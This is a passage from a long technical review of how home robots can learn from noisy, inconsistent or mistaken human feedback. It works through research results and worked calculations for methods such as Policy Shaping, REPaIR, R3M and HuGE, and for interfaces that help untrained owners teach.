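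If the robot misjudges only how consistently a person picks the better option, it still ranks all policies correctly, as Skalse and Abate showed in their earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The same is true of the comparison formula, because a wrong β scales every gap equally. Random slips and a liking for busy robots can change the policy because they don't scale the gaps equally.

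The two groups agree that tiny errors can be disastrous in the worst case, but Hong and colleagues expect typical errors to do much less harm. Their experiments support this, but covered only a few simple games. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid part of the problem. Few owners' wishes involve huge gains and losses that almost cancel, but an engineer who rules out such reward functions must be careful not to rule out what the owner wants.

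### How one criticism spreads

A robot that learned about each situation separately would need a comment on each one, so learning methods apply what the robot has learned, including its mistakes, to similar situations. Suppose the robot predicts an owner's approval by adding a weight for "paper" and a weight for "on the sofa", both starting at zero. After each comment, it changes the weights that apply by half the difference between the comment and its prediction.

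A woman says "bad" (−1) when her robot takes a magazine from the sofa, because she was still reading it. The robot's weights for reading material and for the sofa both fall to −0.5. It now predicts feedback of −1 for taking a magazine from the sofa. It also predicts −0.5 for picking up a newspaper from the floor or removing a sock from the sofa, though she would have been glad of either.

Later it removes a sock anyway, and she says "good" (+1). That is 1.5 higher than it predicted, so the sofa weight rises by 0.75 to +0.25. This corrects the prediction for socks, but it also raises the prediction for magazines on the sofa from −1 to −0.25, although she has said nothing more about magazines. In a neural network, training determines what counts as similar, so it is hard to predict how much one criticism will change the network's other predictions.

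PEBBLE, the more successful of the two methods in B-Pref, stores the robot's past actions and recalculates all their rewards whenever the reward function changes. This keeps the rewards consistent, but a wrong answer in April can also change what the robot learns from something it did in March. Another method, SURF, uses its learned reward function to answer extra comparisons itself. Li and colleagues found that SURF often did worst of the four methods they compared on the simulated runner, and suggest that it may have multiplied the teacher's errors.

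Unreliable feedback can also harm skills that a robot learned without any feedback. Cheng and colleagues first let simulated robots explore without a teacher, then trained them on comparisons of which 30% were wrong. Performance dropped sharply when this training began. They attribute the drop to the robots' estimates of future reward, which the robots learned from the faulty reward function and then used to adjust a policy that had been improving. The TurtleBot trained with TAMER unlearned behaviour when praise became calmer, even though none of the feedback was wrong.

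### When worse behaviour changes the feedback

A mistake in the policy also changes what the owner sees next, and so what she can teach. Lee and colleagues note that a teacher can give little useful feedback to a robot acting at random, because its behaviour is incoherent and the clips lack variety. An owner may have a similar problem with a robot that has learned something wrong, since she has to choose between two bad attempts.

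The formula shows how much information can be lost this way. With a gap of 2, she picks the better session 88% of the time, and about seven answers are typically enough to put that share two standard errors above 50%. If both sessions are poor and the gap is only 0.2, she picks the better one 55% of the time, and reaching the same confidence takes about 400 answers. If she also slips occasionally, it takes more answers still.

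Real users can add to the problem by giving less feedback when a robot performs badly. Visitors to the atrium often left just after the robot had failed, and people supervising an incompetent robot arm let more of its mistakes pass. B-Pref's skipping teacher doesn't behave like this, because it skips a question only if both clips earn less than about a tenth of the reward the robot currently gets in a clip of that length, and that threshold falls as the robot gets worse. This may be one reason skipping did so little harm in the simulations.

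The decline may also correct itself. In the virtual-dog experiment, people tended to praise a mediocre step by a dog that had behaved badly, and such praise could help a struggling robot recover. But the virtual dog and the robot arm followed fixed plans, so neither experiment could show how a real person's mistake would affect the robot's next behaviour, or how that behaviour would affect the person's next response.

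### How closely simulated mistakes match real ones

Simulated faults resemble some things that people do, such as judging a task by its last moments or hesitating over close choices. Lee and colleagues say that each of their simulated teachers alone may not match a real person exactly, though researchers can combine several faults in one teacher. Skalse and Abate cite research by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between demonstration data from people and from the standard models of behaviour.

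The amount of error is also somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the scale of the rewards. With β fixed at 1, a reward gap of 2 gives 88% correct answers, but if an engineer multiplies all the rewards by ten, the same teacher becomes almost perfect. The "wavering" teacher can therefore make many errors on one task and very few on another for reasons unrelated to people.

B-Pref's teachers also keep the same standard throughout, whereas real users' feedback can depend on how the robot has been behaving. Metz and colleagues include a person's knowledge and tiredness in their formal description of feedback, but B-Pref's teachers never learn or get tired. They answered up to 20,000 questions for the robot-arm tasks, which would take an owner answering ten a day more than five years.

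The simulations are therefore better evidence of which kinds of error are dangerous than of how much damage a particular household would do. For example, the harm from 10% wrong answers depends on where those answers fall, which only data from real people can show. Li and colleagues leave it to future user studies to measure how often non-experts make the errors they simulated.

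## Learning methods that allow for unreliable teachers

The robot that would break a vase to put away two more toys had a feedback model that didn't allow for the teacher's mistakes. One remedy is to include in the model how often a person's comments are right, and to weight each comment accordingly. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues worked out how to do this in *Policy Shaping* (2013) for a teacher who labels actions "right" or "wrong".

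### One number for reliability

The number is C, for consistency. If C is 0.8, four labels out of five are correct. For each action in each situation, the robot subtracts the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones to get a difference, d. If it had no opinion beforehand, the probability that the action is right is

Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

Suppose an owner has given two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones for putting a magazine in the rack. If her consistency C is 0.8, the probability that the rack is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If C is 0.6, the probability is only 69%, and the robot needs a difference of seven to reach 94%. Her mistakes cancel some of her correct labels, so each label on a right action adds only 2C − 1 to the difference on average, which is 0.6 when C is 0.8 and 0.2 when C is 0.6. To reach 94%, she would need to give about three labels at the higher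 consistency and about 35 at the lower one.

The robot multiplies these probabilities by those it has learned from trial and error. If its experience favours the drawer over the rack by 70% to 30%, and the labels give 94% for the rack and 50% for the drawer, the rack's share rises from 30% to 45%. The robot treats labels as evidence about its actions, not as rewards, so it gains nothing by moving back and forth in front of the basket to collect praise.

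In practice, the robot isn't told the value of C. If it assumes 0.8 and the true value is 0.6, it will put the probability that an action is right at 94% when it should be 69%, and will often settle on the wrong action too early. More labels would eventually correct this, because right actions still get more praise than criticism. When C is below one half, however, right actions get more criticism than praise. If the owner is right about an action only 30% of the time, ten labels on a right action typically give a difference of −4. A robot that assumes 0.8 then puts the probability that the action is right at 0.4%, and further labels only lower it. If the robot knew that C was 0.3, it would reach 97% from the same labels, because criticism from someone who is usually wrong is evidence that the action is right.

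Griffith and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher in small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger. When only 55% of the labels were right, the learner still did somewhat better than one with no teacher. With perfect labels on one action in ten, it did about as well as with no teacher. Rival methods that converted labels into numerical rewards sometimes did worse than having no teacher. In these tests, however, the learner knew the true value of C, the probability that a label is right. The researchers also gave it wrong values when the true C was 0.8. Assuming 0.55 made the labels almost useless, while assuming 1.0 sped up learning. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can still produce a bad policy, especially when feedback is very infrequent, as it would be at home. A robot that assumes its owner is never wrong would rule out an action after one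 mistaken "no", and might not get another label for that action for weeks.

### Policy Shaping with real teachers

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers from a university campus. The volunteers labelled actions in recorded Pac-Man games, and a learner then used their labels with C fixed at 0.7. A program that knew one winning strategy also labelled the same recordings. The table shows the learner's average score over 1,000 games on two boards.

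| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers | 462 | 413 |

The researchers had expected the program to be the better teacher. But it criticised any action that differed from its own strategy, even one that was part of another way to win, whereas people could approve of several good strategies.

The volunteers made no comment on about 30% of the actions. Counting silence as "right" helped the learner, even when the researchers had told people that silence would count against an action. Labelling every action "right" also worked better than labelling every action "wrong". These results may not apply to a clumsy home robot, because the recorded play in these games was better than random.

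The formula assumes that whether one label is right doesn't affect whether the next one is. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. In her first week, the owner in the rug example praised the robot ten times for clipping the corner. With C at 0.8, the robot would then calculate about a one-in-a-million chance that this route was wrong. Her ten scoldings in the second week would return the probability to 50%, where it was before she gave any feedback.

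A single C also ignores how wrong an action is. People often praise a near miss, which Policy Shaping counts as a mistake. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, instead assume that praise becomes less likely as an action gets further from the one the person prefers:

P(praise) = μ · exp(−(a − λ)² / 2σ²)

Here a is the action, λ is the preferred action, μ is the chance of praise when the robot takes the preferred action, and σ measures the person's tolerance for other actions. Suppose the action is setting a lamp's brightness level, μ is 0.9 and σ is 1.5. The owner then praises her preferred level 90% of the time, the next level 72% of the time, and a level three steps away 12% of the time. The program estimates her preference and her habits together, much as I-SABL does with silence.

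Forty students used the method to set the lighting in a room for reading, watching videos and talking. They needed 6.0 steps per situation on average, compared with 8.2 with I-SABL and 7.9 when they chose the levels themselves. Those who chose for themselves tended to overshoot, for example by going from too bright to very dark. But each test ended when the student was satisfied, and He and colleagues counted the final level as the preferred one. The method also needs actions that lie on a scale, such as brightness levels, rather than separate options such as a rack, a drawer and a recycling bin.

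Counting labels for each situation is impractical in a living room, where no two situations are identical. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz use a neural network to generalise from labels without assuming that any given label is correct. So far they have tested it only in simulation.

### Checking comments against results

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, presents REPaIR, a 2020 method that checks people's comments against a simple reward function instead of assuming that most of them are right. The researchers take the reward function to be correct. A robot learning to pick up a cup might earn 100 points for grasping it, lose 10 for closing its gripper on air and lose one for each move.

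After every attempt, the robot takes each action that drew a comment and looks up the best total it has ever earned in an attempt that included both that action and that comment. It rescales these totals so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. The rescaled total is its trust in praise for the action, and its trust in criticism is 1 minus that number. The robot keeps a comment it trusts highly, reverses one it trusts very little and ignores anything in between.

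Suppose the totals range from −25 to 95, and the robot once earned 89 after moving left, which its owner had called "bad". The rescaled total is 114 / 120 = 0.95, so the robot's trust in her criticism is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. If the lower threshold is 0.05, the robot changes her "bad" to "good". The reasoning is that a move can't be disastrous if the robot has done very well after making it.

The researchers simulated a robot that had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. Its teacher was right about some states and wrong about the others. They added REPaIR to Policy Shaping and compared it with Policy Shaping alone at ten values of C. The table shows at how many of those values REPaIR did better.

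| States with correct feedback | REPaIR better | No clear difference | REPaIR worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 3 |

REPaIR is therefore a reasonable choice for an engineer who doesn't know how reliable an owner will be. One who does know could do better by setting C to match that reliability. Feedback had to be correct in at least 60% of states for Policy Shaping with REPaIR to beat a learner that ignored feedback, and below that level REPaIR mainly reduced the harm from incorrect feedback.

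Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also tried REPaIR on a real robot arm that learned to grasp a cup. A camera system gave the feedback instead of a person, and its errors were systematic because the gripper completely hid the cup in a quarter of the positions. The arm scored 1,788 with REPaIR, 1,680 with Policy Shaping at a C of 0.8, and 1,027 at a C of 0.2. With only five runs of each version, the differences could easily be chance (p = 0.44).

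REPaIR needs a correct reward function, which limits what it can do in a home. A gripper can detect that it is holding a cup, but no sensor can detect whether a leaflet is rubbish. REPaIR can overrule an owner who is wrong about how to reach a goal, but it cannot correct a goal that the owner has expressed badly.

### Dropping answers that don't fit

Methods that learn from preference comparisons usually have no separate reward to check the answers against, so they look for answers that don't fit the rest. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) describes one way to do this. An engineer who expects 20% of the answers to be wrong has the program keep the 80% that best fit a single reward function and drop the others.

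R3M, the method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024), keeps every answer but attaches an adjustable number to each one. The number stays at zero for an ordinary answer and rises for a very surprising one, which reduces that answer's influence on the reward function. R3M was more robust than the usual method in almost every test with simulated teachers who wavered, judged short-sightedly or made random mistakes, particularly when there were many errors. Answers with raised numbers were also more likely to be wrong.

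RIME, Cheng and colleagues' filter, can also reverse answers that strongly contradict its current estimate. TREND, from 2025, trains three reward networks at once. Each network selects the answers that best fit its predictions and passes them to another network for training, which makes each network less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

These methods assume that wrong answers are in the minority and don't follow a pattern. That assumption fails for the owner who favoured busy robots. She picked the tidier session in 27 of 100 answers and the untidier one in 73, and the robot inferred a gap of −1. A program that drops the 20 worst-fitting answers will drop 20 of the 27 that were right. That leaves 7 against 73, and the inferred gap changes to ln(7/73), or about −2.3. The true gap was 2 in favour of the tidier session, so the robot's error grows from 3 to about 4.3, while the remaining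 answers look more consistent.

Filters can also remove answers that reflect a real exception. Suppose an owner wants everything off the floor except a half-finished jigsaw, and only five of her 100 answers concern the jigsaw. Those five may fit the overall pattern worst and be filtered out as mistakes.

### Input that no known goal explains

A person's signal may look wrong because the goals the robot knows don't include what she cares about. Andreea Bobu and colleagues developed a method for detecting this in demonstrations and physical corrections. The robot estimates both the person's goal and how well any of the goals it knows can explain her behaviour. If none explains it well, the robot learns less from it.

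In a simplified version of the calculation, a robot carrying a cup can represent only two goals its owner might have, keeping the arm away from the vase and keeping it close to the table, and initially gives them equal probability. She pushes the arm up and towards the vase to avoid a laptop underneath, a goal the robot can't represent. It calculates that she would push this way with probability 0.01 if she wanted the arm away from the vase and 0.04 if she wanted it close to the table. A standard method compares only these two numbers, so it assigns an 80% probability to her wanting the arm close to the table, even though she just pushed it up.

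If the robot allows a 20% chance that her push has nothing to do with either goal, and assumes such a push is equally likely to go in any of five directions, the probability of this push becomes 0.8·0.01 + 0.2·0.2 = 0.048 for the vase and 0.8·0.04 + 0.2·0.2 = 0.072 for staying low. The robot is now only 60% sure that she wants the arm low, and puts the chance that neither goal explains her push at two in three. A push that fits a known goal would still teach it nearly as much as before. If the original probabilities had been 0.6 for the vase and 0.04 for staying low, the robot would have become 88% sure about the vase, compared with 94% under the standard method.

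This protects the robot from a false conclusion but doesn't teach it about laptops. The owner will see that her push had little effect and probably push again. The robot also can't tell from one push whether she cares about something it doesn't know about or just moved clumsily. If the laptop had been next to the vase, her push would have fitted the vase goal very well, and the robot would have learned the wrong lesson with no sign that anything was missing.

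### Using feedback only to steer exploration

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, let people influence where a robot explores but not what it counts as success. Their method is called human-guided exploration, or HuGE. It works in four steps:

1. A person sees two pictures of situations the robot has reached and picks the one closer to the goal.
2. A network uses these answers to estimate how far each situation is from the goal.
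3. The robot returns to a situation that seems close and tries random movements from there.
4. The robot learns how to reach every situation it has ended up in. If it finds itself at the fridge, it stores that attempt as a correct example of getting to the fridge.

The last step doesn't use people's answers, so a mistake can send the robot to the wrong place but can't teach it a false way of getting anywhere. The robot also sometimes picks situations that seem far away, because it chooses each one with a probability proportional to exp(−α · estimated distance), where α sets how much it relies on the estimates. With α at 1 and estimated distances of 1 and 3, it picks the closer situation 88% of the time. If people's mistakes had swapped the two distances, it would still start from the situation that is actually closer about one time in eight.

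In MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, lead author Marcel Torne contrasts HuGE with methods that train directly on a reward function learned from people, where "the agent would take the reward function too seriously". In tests with simulated feedback, HuGE took longer to learn as errors increased but still reached the goal.

To test the method with real people, the researchers recruited 109 unpaid volunteers in 13 countries from their collaborators' acquaintances. The volunteers guided a simulated robot arm that had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. A person took less than two minutes on average to make 30 comparisons. The robot did better with the crowd's 2,678 labels than with labels from a program or with 1,670 labels from four people. The larger number of labels may explain the crowd's advantage over the four people.

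A real robot learned to move socks on a table and to draw the letter U. MIT News reports that the crowd gave the feedback for these tasks, but according to the paper's appendix, one person labeled each task. Moving the socks took about 130 labels over 20 to 30 hours (the paper gives both figures), or one every 9 to 14 minutes. That pace would suit an owner who seldom comments, although the robot started with five demonstrations.

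HuGE needs the goal in advance, for example as a picture of the finished state, but a home robot is often still trying to find out what the goal is. Mistakes made while exploring also do more than waste time if the robot can't undo them. In the drawing task, a wrong stroke stayed on the board for the rest of the attempt, so Torne and colleagues had to make the robot explore more cautiously. A script wiped the board between attempts, but some damage in a home, such as a broken vase, can't be undone.

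### When members of a household disagree

The answers from Torne's volunteers could be pooled safely because the volunteers all had the same goal, but people who share a home may have different goals. Suppose one parent says "right" six times when the robot puts the television remote in the drawer, and the other says "wrong" four times. Policy Shaping takes the difference of two and, with C at 0.8, calculates a 94% probability that the drawer is right. Neither parent has made a mistake, but the robot follows the preference of the one who gave feedback more often.

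A separate model for each person avoids this but gives each model less data. Suppose four family members each give four tidying sessions a score out of ten, with a typical random error of two points. If the robot uses only one person's ratings, it will estimate her taste to within about one point. Averaging all 16 ratings reduces the random error to half a point but moves the estimate towards the family's average taste. Pooling is more accurate if her taste is within about 0.87 points of that average. Once each person has given 16 ratings, pooling helps only if she is within about 0.43 points. It therefore makes sense for the robot to start with the family's average and move towards each person's own ratings as they accumulate, provided it can recognise who is speaking.

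People can also differ in reliability. Suppose a parent with a C of 0.8 says "right" twice about the drawer, and a child with a C of 0.6 says "wrong" three times for fun. A model that uses a C of 0.7 for both gives the drawer a probability of 30%, while a model that uses each person's own C gives it 83%. But the child could also give the same labels because they prefer the table, and then the robot would be wrong to discount them.

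In one version of Ji and Chen's 2025 method, reward models trained on different people vote on which behaviour is better. Voting works well if everyone wants the same thing and makes different mistakes. In a family with lasting disagreements, the person with unusual tastes would lose every vote. Keeping the models separate would record that person's wishes, but the robot would still need a rule for when people who disagree are together. Cobot could combine its users' preferences because the people in its chat room didn't have to agree on a shared choice, such as what to watch on television.

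### Noise to remove or information about the teacher?

A filter can't distinguish a joking child from one who prefers the table, because both depart from what the robot predicts. Hilpert and colleagues object that methods for learning from inaccurate feedback, including REPaIR, treat human variability as "a technical hurdle to be overcome". They argue that the variation gives insight into a teacher's mental model. For example, a robot that detected that its owner had stopped coaching it and started rearranging the furniture could change how it interacts with her.

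Hilpert and colleagues haven't shown that a robot would learn better this way, because their participants didn't teach one. Researchers have measured how well the filtering methods work, but mostly with simulated teachers whose errors were added at random. Random errors contain no information about the teacher, so these tests can't show what a filter would discard from a real person's teaching.

The Pac-Man volunteers offer some support for Hilpert's side. Some of their approvals were errors when judged against the program's one winning strategy, and a filter built around that strategy would have removed them. Those approvals were probably what made the volunteers better teachers. COACH and I-SABL also use variation that a filter would remove, by relating it to the robot's past behaviour or to a person's habits. However, a more detailed model of the teacher requires more estimates. Ten comments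 a month may be enough to estimate C roughly, but not to estimate an owner's standards, her tolerance and the meaning of her silences as well.

Variation in feedback is more worth modelling if the robot can predict it from something it can observe, such as who spoke, when, and what the robot had been doing beforehand. The rug owner gave ten "good"s followed by ten "no"s for the same route. If those twenty responses had come in random order, the chance of all the "good"s coming first would have been one in 184,756. Policy Shaping ignores the order, so it misses the clearest sign that something had changed. But the order doesn't show what changed. She may have raised her standard because the robot had improved, or she may have bought a more expensive rug.

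## Designing home robots that untrained people can teach

The rug owner praised the corner route for a week because she couldn't see what the robot was learning from her praise. A learning method can only estimate afterwards what she meant. Designers can also try to improve the feedback itself by showing her what the robot has learned or explaining how it learns.

### Comparing what a teacher meant with what the robot learned

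Richter and colleagues tested their score for mental model mismatch with 150 people from an online platform. Each taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle similar to sudoku, in which no two pieces in a row or column may share a colour, shape or size. People taught the robot by showing it three pieces at a time. If the three had different colours, it learned the concept "different colours", and if all three were blue, it learned "blue". The robot couldn't learn from words, but people also typed up to ten words about what they were trying to teach. A language model matched these words to a list of the concepts the robot could learn.

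The score for one turn is

S = 1 − (learned concepts that the person intended) / (all concepts learned)

and a turn that teaches nothing scores 1. Suppose someone types "different colours" and shows a small blue circle, a medium red square and a small yellow triangle. The shapes differ as well as the colours, so the robot learns two concepts, of which she intended one. The score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The program averaged the scores so far and turned the result into feedback from an on-screen "supervisor", so that people wouldn't think the robot could read their typing.

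The formula leaves out anything the person meant to teach but didn't. In one of the paper's examples, a person wants to teach different shapes and colours, but the robot learns only the colours. Richter and colleagues score this as 0.5, but their formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match, so it is unclear which calculation produced the feedback in the experiment.

Fifty people got feedback based on the score. Another 50 found out only whether their last turn had taught the robot anything, and the remaining 50 got no feedback from the supervisor. Everyone had up to 25 turns, typed their intentions, and saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth turn. The last two columns show how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that they had a correct mental model of the robot and that the teaching had frustrated them.

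| Feedback | Final score, share of maximum | Correct mental model | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on intentions | 80.9% | 2.06 | 4.56 |
| Whether the robot learned anything | 73.4% | 2.24 | 4.28 |
| None | 68.3% | 2.28 | 4.48 |

The advantage of intention-based feedback over the simpler kind is barely statistically significant. The researchers used a one-sided test, t(98) = 1.66, which gave p just under 0.05. A two-sided test would have given about 0.10. The evidence for an advantage over no feedback is stronger (p = 0.003).

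People who got the intention-based feedback did not report understanding the robot better. Richter and colleagues suggest that the feedback helped because it withheld approval when someone taught a concept by accident. For example, a person who was thinking about shapes but happened to show three different colours got no encouragement to carry on. People could therefore teach better without learning why, which would explain why their scores rose but their ratings of their own understanding did not.

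The method would be harder to use in a living room, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts a robot might learn there. Few owners would also type out their intentions, though a robot could use the explanations some people give anyway.

### Showing what the robot can do now

A robot can also show its teacher what it would do in situations she hasn't demonstrated. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, tested this with people who had no background in robotics or machine learning. Thirty of them guided a small robot arm through a maze. The arm had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a start zone, and the researchers checked its learned paths from 140 points. They measured teaching by

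efficiency = (share of points from which the robot succeeds) / (number of demonstrations)

so nine demonstrations that cover 90% of the points give an efficiency of 10%.

Median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback. It was 13.4% when people saw a picture after each demonstration showing the robot's successful paths in green and its failures in red. Adding rules about where to start the next demonstration brought it to 14.0%, which was not significantly better than the picture alone. The paper calls the rise from 7.6% to 13.4% an improvement of about 180%, but it is an improvement of 76%, since the new figure is about 1.8 times the old one. Everyone tried all three conditions, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

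People without the picture tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven of the 30 taught the robot reasonably well. With the picture, all of them got close to full coverage.

The second experiment used physical attempts because nobody can draw every possible path through a living room. Thirty-six workers at a horticultural site taught a larger arm to lift plants out of a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. They worked in four groups of nine, and each person taught for three sessions of up to 15 minutes. The last two columns of the table give totals for each group.

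| What the robot attempted during teaching | Mean efficiency | Demonstrations that added little | Plants it had not learned to handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| The plant just demonstrated | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Four corner plants and the central one | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |
| Plants the person chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |

Repeating the last demonstration helped people notice when they had demonstrated the wrong plant, but it didn't help them see where the robot needed more examples. People who chose their own tests did little better, which suggests that novices don't know how to test a learning robot. Testing on five plants chosen by the researchers worked best.

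However, the group with the highest efficiency also left the robot with the most plants it couldn't handle. Efficiency is calculated by dividing by the number of demonstrations, and later demonstrations usually add less than early ones, so stopping early improves the score. Each attempt took about 25 seconds, so the five attempts after each demonstration took up about two minutes of the session. Sena and Howard suggest that people either ran out of time or thought the robot had seen enough. An owner who wants her whole table cleared may do better with a less efficient lesson that covers everything on it.

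Augmented reality, which overlays computer images on a view of the room, can replace some of these slow physical attempts. In *Teaching the Teacher* (2026), Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues combined augmented reality with advice from a language model. Their 48 participants taught a robot arm to set a table and mix potting soil. They divided each job into skills, such as going to the sand bucket, demonstrated each skill once by guiding the arm, and then combined the skills into recipes.

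The language model generated comments on the list of skills before anyone moved the arm. A headset showed an animated robot performing a learned skill in the room, on up to four objects at once. Every group could also replay skills on the real arm. The researchers later ran the recipes, including some for new tasks and rearranged objects, and measured how much of each task the robot completed.

| Help available | Average task completion |
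|---|---|
| Neither | 19.3% |
| Language model | 31.3% |
| Headset | 31.9% |
| Both | 55.6% |

The two kinds of help seem to address different mistakes. A robot needs both a sensible list of skills and a usable demonstration of each, so fixing one achieves little if the other is still poor. If each kind of help multiplied performance independently, performance with both would be about 52%, close to the actual result. With 12 people in each group, this match could be partly luck.

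People with both kinds of help spent longer teaching than those with neither or with the headset alone. The language model also generated comments on images of individual demonstrations, but these didn't improve teaching, partly because the model sometimes misidentified objects or described ones that weren't there. The researchers left these comments out of their final system.

People with both kinds of help also predicted the robot's performance more accurately than those with neither, but they may not have understood the robot any better. A simpler explanation is that everyone made similar predictions. If everyone had expected the robot to complete 60% of a task, they would have been wrong by about 4 points in the best group and 41 in the worst. The result therefore doesn't establish a link between better beliefs and better teaching, which the earlier experiment with nonverbal feedback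 also failed to show.

### Manuals, tutorials and videos

Most machines come with a manual instead of a live adviser. Cakmak and Takayama (2014), in *Teaching People How to Teach Robots*, left 30 people alone with a PR2 robot and asked them to program it to move a pill bottle and fold a towel. The participants moved its arms by hand and gave it fixed spoken commands, such as "save pose". All of them had a one-page manual. Ten also had a written tutorial with exercises, and another ten had a video of someone doing those exercises, which lasted less than four minutes.

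The video worked best. People given the video programmed the first skill significantly faster than those given only the manual. They also took less time overall (25 minutes compared with 31), though that difference could be due to chance. Only one of them called the experimenter for help, compared with four people who had the tutorial and eight who had only the manual. Everything the experimenter told these callers was already in the manual.

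All ten people with the video watched it to the end, while only two of the ten with the tutorial finished it. The robot, a PR2, often misheard commands, which made written steps harder to follow. Cakmak and Takayama caution that the benefit of the video may be superficial and that trial and error still mattered. The PR2 also only replayed the poses that people saved, so they were learning how to operate it rather than how a robot generalises from examples.

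Showing people examples of mistakes may help them remember how a robot behaves. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people the policies of two simulated robots that moved around small grids. Correcting wrong examples and explaining their reasoning helped participants remember the policies over time. However, the robots' policies were fixed, so the study doesn't show that such lessons would make people better at teaching robots.

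### Leading people to answer as the robot assumes

Instructions can also cover how to judge the robot's behavior. The usual model of preference comparisons assumes that people compare how much the robot achieved in each clip, while another assumes that they compare how close it came to the best it could have done.

Suppose that in clip A the robot has time to put away three toys but puts away only one. In clip B it starts across the room from the toys and drives straight towards them, but the clip ends before it gets there. An owner will pick A if she judges by what the robot achieved, but B if she judges by missed opportunities, because the robot wasted no time in that clip. If the robot is wrong about how she judges, it will learn the wrong lesson from her answer, even if she chose carefully.

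In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the preference model, whereas researchers usually try to make the model fit people. One method showed people the quantities that the model uses. This requires knowing the reward function in advance, so the researchers present it only as a proof of concept. They also tried training people to follow a particular model and changing the wording of the question.

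The new wording brought answers closer to the assumed model, but the effect was significant only for certain models in certain settings. A home robot might ask its owner either "When did I get more done?" or "When did I make better choices?" The wording is meant to change how she expresses her wishes without changing the wishes. Neither question would remove a bias towards robots that look busy.

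### Should the person or the robot adapt?

Designers disagree about whether the robot or the teacher should do most of the adapting. Sena and Howard argue for helping the teacher. They point out that a robot can reject inconsistent demonstrations, but this doesn't help the person give better ones. They also argue that a robot's questions cannot replace a good teacher.

*Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions* (2021) argues that robots should adapt to each person's natural way of teaching. The researchers analysed how ten people taught a robot and used two of them to illustrate the argument. Ten people are enough to show that teaching styles differ, but not that a robot would learn more by adapting to them. The experiments with Sophie provide some evidence on this. Sophie learned with fewer failures once it undid its last action after criticism, and the players needed no training for this.

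Training people to teach a home robot has practical drawbacks. It helps only those who receive it, and a visiting grandchild may not be among them. It can also go out of date. If a company teaches owners to praise small improvements and then installs a learning method that expects them to apply a fixed standard, the trained owners may give worse feedback than untrained ones.

Adapting the robot to each person requires evidence about that person, and most people supply little. In her first hour with the robot, an owner could learn from a short video something about herself that the robot would need months of her comments to infer.

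The two approaches can be combined. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) describes a system that estimates how a person's demonstrations fall short and gives that person feedback. In a driving simulator, the feedback improved people's demonstrations in two respects, and the learner did better on new tasks (p = 0.045).

The right approach probably depends on the mistake. A person can stop demonstrating the same plant twice once she sees that the repeat adds nothing. Her half-second reaction time is hard to change, so a learning method should allow for it. A rising standard is harder to classify, because she could learn to judge every trip by the same rule, but COACH can also use her comments as they are.

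### When the robot and its teacher perceive different things

Even a well-trained teacher will mislead a robot if she is mistaken about what it is doing. Knox, Stone and Breazeal ran into this problem in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, when they used TAMER to train the humanoid robot Nexi. Nexi turned, moved forward or stayed still, depending on the position of an object that the trainer moved. The trainer pressed one button to reward the robot and another to punish it.

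Nearly all the failed sessions went wrong because the trainer saw a different situation from the one TAMER recorded. When TAMER chose a new action, Nexi's movement took a moment to change visibly, so the trainer could be judging the old movement while TAMER credited the feedback to the new action. Knox and colleagues made turning actions last 2.5 seconds and all other actions 1.5 seconds, so that the trainer had time to see each one and respond.

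The most common problem was that the object went out of range of the cameras tracking it, and the robot kept acting as if the object were still in its last known position. The trainer might then punish behaviour that was correct given the information the robot had. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object.

After that, each of the four remaining behaviours took less than ten minutes of active training, compared with 27 minutes for the first. But Knox was the only trainer, and by then he had more practice and a better strategy, so the times don't show how much the alarm contributed. A home robot could similarly say "I can't see the magazine" before its owner scolds it for ignoring the magazine.

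### Confirmation, undo and limits

Several of these experiments tested displays of what a robot had learned or perceived. They provide much less evidence about three other features that would help owners control what their robots learn.

One is confirmation before a lasting change. KnowNo asks about a single action, and SEED's trainers approved each choice before the arm moved. A robot could also ask about the rule it is about to adopt, for example, "Should I always leave magazines on the sofa?" Such a question is worth asking if

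p · n · c > q

where p is the chance that the rule is wrong, n is how often the robot would apply it before anyone noticed, c is the cost of each mistake and q is the cost of interrupting. Suppose p is 0.2, c is 1 and q is 2. For a single action, the expected cost of a mistake is 0.2, so the robot should go ahead. For a rule it would apply 30 times, the cost is 6, so it should ask. These studies did not test confirmation of rules, and an owner who gets such questions every day may start saying yes without listening.

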